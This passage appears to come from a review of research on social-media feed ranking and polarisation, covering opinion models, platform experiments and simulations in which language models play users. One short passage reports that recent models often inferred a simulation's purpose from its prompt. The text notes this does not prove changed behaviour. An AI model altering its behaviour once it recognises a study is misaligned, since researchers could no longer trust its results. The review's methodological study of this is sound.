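A ranking that provokes arguments would reduce polarisation if people average their opinions with those they encounter, but it would be much worse than a filter bubble if distant opinions repel them. The laboratory evidence for repulsion is weak, as the last section showed, but the partners in those experiments merely stated an opinion and did not insult anyone. The weak evidence may therefore not mean that X's ranking is harmless or helpful, because arguments on X can include insults.

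Most opinion models do not distinguish a post's position from its tone. A post that argues for lower immigration and a post that calls everybody who disagrees a danger to the country may both have an opinion value of 0.8, and in the model they have the same effect on a reader. In the Piccardi experiments, the second kind of post changed how people felt about the other party, regardless of who wrote it. To represent that, a model would need at least two numbers for each agent, an opinion and a feeling towards the other side, and a tone as well as a position for each post.

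Facebook's ranking may be closer to the modelled filter than X's is. According to the earlier version of the Milli paper, Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's ranking increased content from both sides, but more from the user's own. A modeller describing "the algorithm" therefore has to specify the platform and year.

### One user at a time

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. In Nyhan's study, about one American Facebook user in 20,000 had a changed feed, so a participant would rarely have had a friend who was also in the treated group. This design is good for measuring how a feed affects its reader, but it cannot measure what happens when everybody's feed changes, which is usually what the models simulate.

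The two-community example from the section on filtering shows how much the effect of changing one person's ties can differ from the effect of changing everyone's. When each person has 20 ties within their own side and five across the divide, opinions settle at ±0.09. If an experimenter replaces four of one person's five cross-ties with ties to her own side, her opinion moves from 0.09 to 0.12, since all her contacts are still moderate. If the platform does the same to everybody, opinions move to ±0.33. The experiment would detect an effect of 0.03 when the real effect of the policy is 0.24, and measuring opinions more accurately would not correct the error.

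An experiment on one person can be misleading about the direction of the effect on a whole population. In the two-group version of Baumann's model, giving one person a more mixed feed moved her towards neutral. If everybody's like-minded share fell from 72 to 56 per cent instead, the two camps would merge and the whole population would end up on one side, at an opinion of about 1.84, more than twice as extreme as before. The experiment on one person could not have revealed this. Nobody knows whether a real population would behave the same way.

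In a commentary titled *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also changes what people write. People learn from it which messages spread, and over time this alters what is available to everybody. In Gauthier's data from X, posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so its users see many examples of popular posts to learn from. Banisch and Olbrich model this learning in a simple form, with agents who voice whatever gets approval.

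If Clementson is right, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one underestimates the effect of ranking. Milli's team found that 46 per cent of ranked political tweets were hostile, against 38 per cent of the newest ones, a difference of 8 points. But people wrote those newest tweets on a platform that had ranked posts for years. If, hypothetically, only 30 per cent would have been hostile without ranking, its full effect would be 16 points, and the comparison would miss half of it because both timelines contain it. The real figure is unknown, since there is no version of the platform without ranking to measure. Milli and colleagues make the same argument about their own results, and add that the studies of Facebook's ranking share the problem.

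Experiments in which people leave a platform remove more of this accumulated exposure, including the accounts that users found through the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and leaving it before the 2020 election slightly reduced reported support for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. In both cases, everyone else stayed online, still posting and still talking to the people who left. To test what the models predict for a whole network, a platform would have to change the feed for entire communities at once, including the people who write most of the posts, and keep it that way long enough to see whether they write differently.

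## What changes when language models play the users?

Outside researchers cannot change a platform's feed for a whole community, but they can build a small imitation of the platform and use a language model to simulate all its users. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it is given. In a generative social simulation, the model's output determines what each agent writes, shares and follows. The model also processes posts as text, so their tone can matter as well as their position.

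### From survey answers to a network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple platform of this kind. Each agent is based on one respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters. Software turns the respondent's answers into a persona, a list of statements addressed to the language model. An example in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes a 32-year-old married woman from California, a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves journalists and hates the National Rifle Association. The software writes "love" for a rating of 90 or more on the survey's feeling thermometer and "hate" for 10 or less. The language model then adds an occupation and hobbies, and writes a short public biography for other agents to read.

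At each step the simulation picks one agent and gives the language model that agent's persona and a feed of ten posts. Five come from accounts the agent follows and five from accounts it does not follow, and posts with more reposts are more likely to appear. The agent can repost one of them or share one of ten news headlines with a comment. If it reposts, it sees the author's biography and follower count and decides whether to follow them.

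Reposting spreads posts and also builds the network. If Ana follows Ben and Ben reposts Cleo, Cleo's post can reach Ana, who may repost it and follow Cleo.

The personas are fixed during a run, so agents choose contacts but don't change their minds, as in Holme and Newman's model when φ is 1. This simulation can therefore produce segregation but cannot alter the variance of opinion.

### Three problems and six remedies

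Larooij and Törnberg ran the platform five times, with 500 agents and 10,000 steps each time. GPT-4o-mini played the users in the main runs, and runs with Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same broad patterns.

Agents mostly followed their own party. The E-I index averaged −0.84, so only about 8 per cent of ties crossed party lines. The top 10 per cent of agents held 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and 10 per cent of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when all agents have the same number and close to 1 when one agent has them all, was 0.83. Agents with stronger partisan feelings had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged 0.11, so partisan strength explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01.

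The researchers then tried six remedies from earlier work, in stronger forms than a company would plausibly adopt.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | E-I index of −0.84 |
| Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | Much more equal attention (Gini of 0.51), no less segregation, stronger link between partisanship and influence |
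| Less-reposted posts get priority | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention, no other improvement |
| Posts from the other party get priority | 188 | Almost no effect |
| Posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | E-I index of −0.74, much weaker link between partisanship and influence, slightly less equal attention |
| Repost and follower counts disappear | 190 | More reposting and following, same structure |
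| Biographies disappear | 192 | Almost no effect |

Even the largest reduction in segregation was small. It brought the index to −0.74, which means that 13 per cent of ties crossed party lines instead of 8, and one of the five runs of the unchanged platform had the same index.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, because they arose without a recommendation algorithm. This is too strong a conclusion about unequal attention, because half of each feed on the unchanged platform favours popular posts. That is a simple algorithm, and removing it cut the largest following from 203 to 56. The conclusion fits segregation better, since no change to the feed affected it much.

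The newest-first feed also gave partisan agents a larger advantage, possibly because extreme posts stand out more among neutral ones. Milli's evidence from Twitter suggests the opposite, although it concerns what users saw rather than who gained followers. The simulated users cannot reply to one another, so the simulation leaves out the arguments that ranking on X seems to have promoted.

### What the persona puts in

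Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, kept the same platform and changed the personas. They removed partisan statements in three stages: first the loves and hates, then the party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and finally the 2020 vote. Every version kept the agent's ideology, the issues it thought most important, its demographic details and its hobbies, so no agent became apolitical. They ran each version ten times with 500 agents played by GPT-4o-mini. Runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2 gave consistent results.

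Before the agents interacted, they answered questions about the two parties. The table compares their answers, and the networks they later formed, with data on real people.

| Statements removed | Thermometer gap between the parties | Traits such as "honest" or "selfish" | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points larger than in the survey | Good traits for own party, bad traits for the other, almost without exception | Almost none |
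| Loves and hates | Same as in the survey | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Loves, hates and party | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Near the real level for Republican agents |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Near the real level for Democratic agents too |

The real-world benchmark for cross-party ties is 21.5 per cent, the level an earlier study found among American legislators on Twitter. Deleting a few sentences took the network from near-complete segregation to something like a real one. But no version matched every benchmark. The version with the right thermometer gap had almost no cross-party ties, and once Democratic agents had a realistic number of them, the gap was too small.

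Legislators are a poor stand-in for ordinary users, as the researchers acknowledge. The follow-back rates in Martel's field experiment provide a rough check. At those rates, someone who met strangers from both parties equally often would have about 21 per cent of their ties with the other party. This is close to the legislators' figure, though that may be a coincidence.

Deleting the same statements only from the public biographies hardly changed the network, which fits the earlier finding that hiding biographies has almost no effect. A possible reason is that the agents' own instructions still specified whom to hate, even though the agents could no longer see who belonged to which party.

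Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, meaning how much a topic matters to a person at a given moment. Survey respondents are asked for a position on every question, whether or not they care about it. Somebody who rates the National Rifle Association at 8 out of 100 may not have thought about it for years. In the persona, that rating becomes a statement that the agent hates the association, and the language model receives it again with every decision. Even a statement such as "You never talk about politics" can make politics more salient. The language model determines how strongly each statement affects behaviour, which the modeller would set directly in a numerical model.

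To test this, the team added a sentence to each persona saying that the agent loved soccer, for half of them, or hated it, for the other half. Political division did not change. As the political statements disappeared, division over soccer grew, as salience predicts, but it soon levelled off and stayed far below division over politics. The test is suggestive at best, because agents on this platform mostly respond to news, which gives them less reason to act on their view of soccer than on their party.

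The result weakens the case that platform design causes segregation. A feed that promotes opponents' posts is unlikely to work if each agent is instructed to hate its opponents. Nobody has yet retested all six remedies with lighter personas, so some may work better than they seemed to.

Michailidis and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers who build personas:

1. Publish the exact text of the persona and the rules that turned survey answers into it.
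2. Report the private persona separately from the biography that other agents see.
3. State which attributes are meant to direct behaviour.
4. Remove statements separately and together, over many runs, and report what changes.
5. Write the same facts in another form. In a study by Ye and co-workers, switching between prose and a bulleted list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.
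6. Compare the results with several findings about real people, and report the mismatches.
7. Repeat the simulation with several language models.
8. Vary whichever part of the simulation the conclusion is about.

The last rule is not enough without the fourth. Larooij and Törnberg varied the platform while keeping the personas fixed, but their conclusion about segregation still depended on the personas.

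### More detail, stronger caricature

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models imitate people more accurately when given a fuller description of them. The study covered 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American election. The researchers had language models answer the same tweets that these people had answered, and compared the replies. One version of each agent received only a score for the person's political leaning. The other received the person's username, biography and 30 past tweets. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, and a small and a large version each of Mistral and DeepSeek.

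The past tweets made most agents more consistent with the person's politics, and also more extreme. When DeepSeek played Republicans, the share of replies that supported their side rose from about 45 to 95 per cent. When it played people the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. If the remaining replies split evenly between the parties, the variance of all the replies in this neutral group, scored −1, 0 or 1, would have risen from 0.29 to 0.87. A simulation built from such agents would lose most of its moderates before the agents began to influence one another.

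The agents also exaggerated signs of partisanship. About 96 per cent of the real tweets had no hashtag, but DeepSeek's agents used hashtags such as #MAGA up to 15 times as often as people did, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. About 5 per cent of the real replies were toxic, and once Google's models had seen a person's tweets, a higher share of theirs were. The models caricatured people on the right more than people on the left.

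Some of this may be because Nudo and colleagues supplied only tweets about the election. They accept that a person's everyday posts might have produced a calmer agent. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini. Richer personas spread out the positions agents took but did not make their wording more varied.

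### Agents that give way too easily

Agents whose opinions can change often have the opposite fault. Yun-Shiuan Chuang and co-workers found in 2024 that networks of language-model agents drift towards consensus unless the researchers induce confirmation bias (described in Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-based Modeling*). This is Abelson's problem again, and inducing confirmation bias is roughly the same as setting a confidence threshold in words.

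Jiang and colleagues measured how inefficient this agreement is by putting language-model agents and Friedkin-Johnsen agents into the same kind of network. The agents' starting opinions came from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. The measure, called the price of anarchy, is the sum of all agents' squared disagreements with their contacts and squared distances from their own innate opinions, divided by the lowest sum possible on that network.

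Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, two connected people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 settle at +1/3 and −1/3. Adding up each person's squared distance from their own innate opinion and from the other's expressed opinion gives a total of 1.78. The lowest possible total is 1.6, at +0.2 and −0.2, so the price of anarchy is 1.11. If both gave way and met at 0, they would no longer disagree, but the total would be 2 and the price of anarchy 1.25.

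Populations of language-model agents ended up less polarised than purely numerical ones, but their price of anarchy was about five times as high. Half of the difference arose because agents had moved away from their own starting positions. Laboratory evidence favours the partly stubborn agents of Friedkin and Johnsen, so disagreement among agents that concede this readily probably ends sooner than it does among real people. Echo chambers formed in every mixture of agents, which is unsurprising because each agent reconnected in every round to the five others whose opinions were closest to its own innate opinion.

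In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran a fake news simulation whose prompt, the text given to the language model, told agents to show confirmation bias. With that instruction, 56 per cent of agents ended up believing the false story, compared with 33 per cent without it. An earlier paper had presented this spread of belief as emerging among the agents, but much of it came from the instruction.

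### An update rule written in words

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used language models to update agents' opinions directly. In their main simulations, 100 agents, played mainly by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, discussed remote work over 200 steps. At each step, one agent wrote a short post. Every agent that saw it then chose a new position from eleven labels, ranging from "as strongly against as you can be" to the equivalent in favour, and the software converted the label to a number between −1 and 1.

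The researchers compared two forms of recommendation. The platform either added 200 ties before the start, as friend suggestions do, or left the ties unchanged and showed each post to four extra readers. In both cases it selected people either by shared contacts or by a mixture of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion. Over ten runs, the final variance averaged 0.64 without recommendation and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with it. The two forms had similar effects.

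Part of the increase came from agents with recommendations reading many more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the number of exposures reached without recommendation, the variance was between 0.68 and 0.72. The remaining gap of 0.04 to 0.08 is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15. Researchers could also confuse the effect of reading more posts with the effect of recommendation in a numerical model that counted steps but not messages.

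Language matters most in their test of tone. They gave recipients with opinions of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 a post in favour of remote work from a sender at +0.6. In half of the trials, the post ended with a sentence saying that anybody who disagreed wasn't paying attention. Recipients moved towards the sender by an average of 0.23 without that sentence and 0.06 with it, and the share who moved towards the sender at all fell from 53 to 27 per cent when it was added. Both posts expressed the same position, so an ordinary bounded confidence or averaging model would predict no difference.

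However, the prompt already contains the expected reaction. It states that an agreeable post can strengthen an agent's view, a convincing one may draw the agent closer, and an extreme or dismissive opposing post can make it move further away. These are reinforcement, assimilative influence and repulsive influence, written as advice instead of equations. The experiment usefully shows that a language model can recognise a dismissive sentence and apply the advice, but it is weak evidence that people react this way.

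The agents also responded differently from the Groningen students in the laboratory experiment described earlier, who moved furthest when opinions were far apart. The agents were most likely to change their opinion when a post was 0.4 to 0.6 away from it. At the maximum distance of 2, the chance was 8 to 24 per cent, depending on the language model. After reading a post from the opposite side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, whereas the students moved away in fewer than one exchange in ten.

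The language models were also biased in opposite directions. Each post read shifted an agent's opinion by an average of 0.029 against remote work with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.022 in favour with GPT-4.1-mini. An agent without recommendations reads about ten posts per run, so if those averages held throughout, the choice of language model alone could move the average opinion by about 0.3 against remote work or 0.2 in favour.

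Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues argue that numerical models also miss the effect of how closely knit each side is. In their runs with GPT-4.1-mini, changing the number of ties within two opposed communities changed how polarisation developed, which doesn't happen under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. But a model doesn't need language to show this kind of effect, since the outcome of Dandekar's biased assimilation model also depends on how much weight people give their own group. Tone is therefore the stronger argument for using a language model.

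### Audits and reruns

Zhou and colleagues audited 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The percentages below include only the studies that gave enough information to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | All studies | 35 studies of polarisation and echo chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85% | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 93% | 100% |
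| Memory | Agents retain something of past rounds | 84% | 95% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | 47% | 46% |
| Unawareness | Language models cannot work out the purpose from the prompt | 38% | 46% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with data on people | 36% | 58% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six criteria. Polarisation research does better than most on realism, but about half of its studies fail on control and on awareness.

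In the unawareness test, six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the aim of a simulation from its instructions in 65 per cent of cases. Earlier models did so in 51 per cent of cases in a smaller pilot review. Better language models may therefore make worse participants, since they are more likely to identify the theory under test. But identifying the aim doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour as a result. Many of the original simulations also ran on weaker models, which might not have identified the aim.

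Language models also judged whether studies met the requirement for control, and the figures depend on which model did the judging. GPT-5.6 Terra found that 28 per cent of studies met it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found that 73 per cent did. On average, the models agreed only moderately with human judges.

The reruns are firmer evidence. One repeated a study in which agents had strongly tended to form "balanced" friendships, where a friend's enemy is also an enemy, as Heider's theory predicts. Balanced groups made up 61 per cent when the prompt listed who liked whom, but 34 per cent when agents had to work it out from conversation. But agents who made friends after talking, without seeing how many friends others had, still formed a network with a few large hubs, as in the original study. That fits Larooij and Törnberg's finding that hiding follower counts leaves attention about as unequal as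 before.

Sarangi and colleagues built software to make such reruns routine. Their scheme, EASE, separates a simulation into its environment, its agents, the engine that schedules their actions, and the evaluation, so that a researcher can replace one part and keep the rest. They used it to rebuild the simulation in *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which agents on three types of network exchanged opinions under a recommendation algorithm. On the network with large hubs, the polarisation measure rose by 0.584 in the original and 0.590 in the rebuilt version. The correlation between agents' opinions and those of their contacts also rose, by 0.670 and 0.579 respectively. On the other two networks, the sizes of some effects differed more.

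They then moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform and replaced parts one at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between neighbours ended at 0.41. It was 0.19 with a simpler memory, and 0.12 when agents also lost the record of their own past opinions. When Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, replaced GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was −0.11. By the test that Starnini and colleagues recommend, the platform produced an echo chamber with GPT-4o-mini but not with Qwen3.5-4B.

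The limit on agents' actions can also affect the results. Sarangi and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B agents use either a newest-first feed or a recommended one. With a limit of 12 actions per round, the feeds made no difference to activity because the agents were all close to the limit. When the limit rose to 20, agents were more active on the recommended feed (16.9 actions against 15.6). But real users don't perform 16 actions on a feed of ten posts, and when the researchers prompted agents to behave more realistically, the difference between feeds shrank or disappeared.

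The bounded confidence model has an explicit threshold, ε, from which anyone can calculate when a consensus will break. A language-model agent has no such number, so researchers have to estimate its behaviour by asking it the same question many times. They can also do fewer runs. Larooij and Törnberg did five per condition because each run of their platform took several hours, whereas Veider's team ran their copy-or-rewire model 500 times at each setting. Language models are still worth using when the question depends on wording, such as whether promoting empathetic posts helps. For questions about thresholds or network structure, a numerical model gives clearer answers with far less computation.

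### People among the agents

Language models can also play the other users in experiments with real people. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 participants each spend ten minutes on a platform resembling X with 30 agents played by GPT-4o-mini. The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, on which many people have no firm view. The agents had written all their posts and comments in advance. Some participants saw agents with extreme opinions who argued emotionally, while others saw moderate agents who admitted uncertainty. The mix of opinions in the feed also varied, and was either balanced or 70 to 30 in favour of one side.

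On a five-point scale, participants rated the discussion among extreme agents as more polarised than the one among moderates (4.5 versus 3.4) and more emotional (3.6 versus 2.4). They also saw less uncertainty among the extreme agents. These ratings are partly a check that the agents followed their instructions, because agents with stronger opinions had been prompted to show more emotion and certainty.

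Participants' own opinions did not change significantly. The largest average shift, 0.41 points against basic income, was in the group with both extreme agents and a feed weighted against the proposal. The other five groups shifted by 0.10 or less. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The pattern resembles the outrage experiments by Brady's team, in which the choice of tweets changed how hostile a network seemed.

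This design avoids the worst of the persona problem because the agents only have to write believable posts, not respond as people would. But if the extreme agents are more extreme than real partisans, the experiment measures reactions to exaggerated views. Each participant was also alone with the agents, which wrote nothing new in response, so the experiment could not follow influence from one person to the next.
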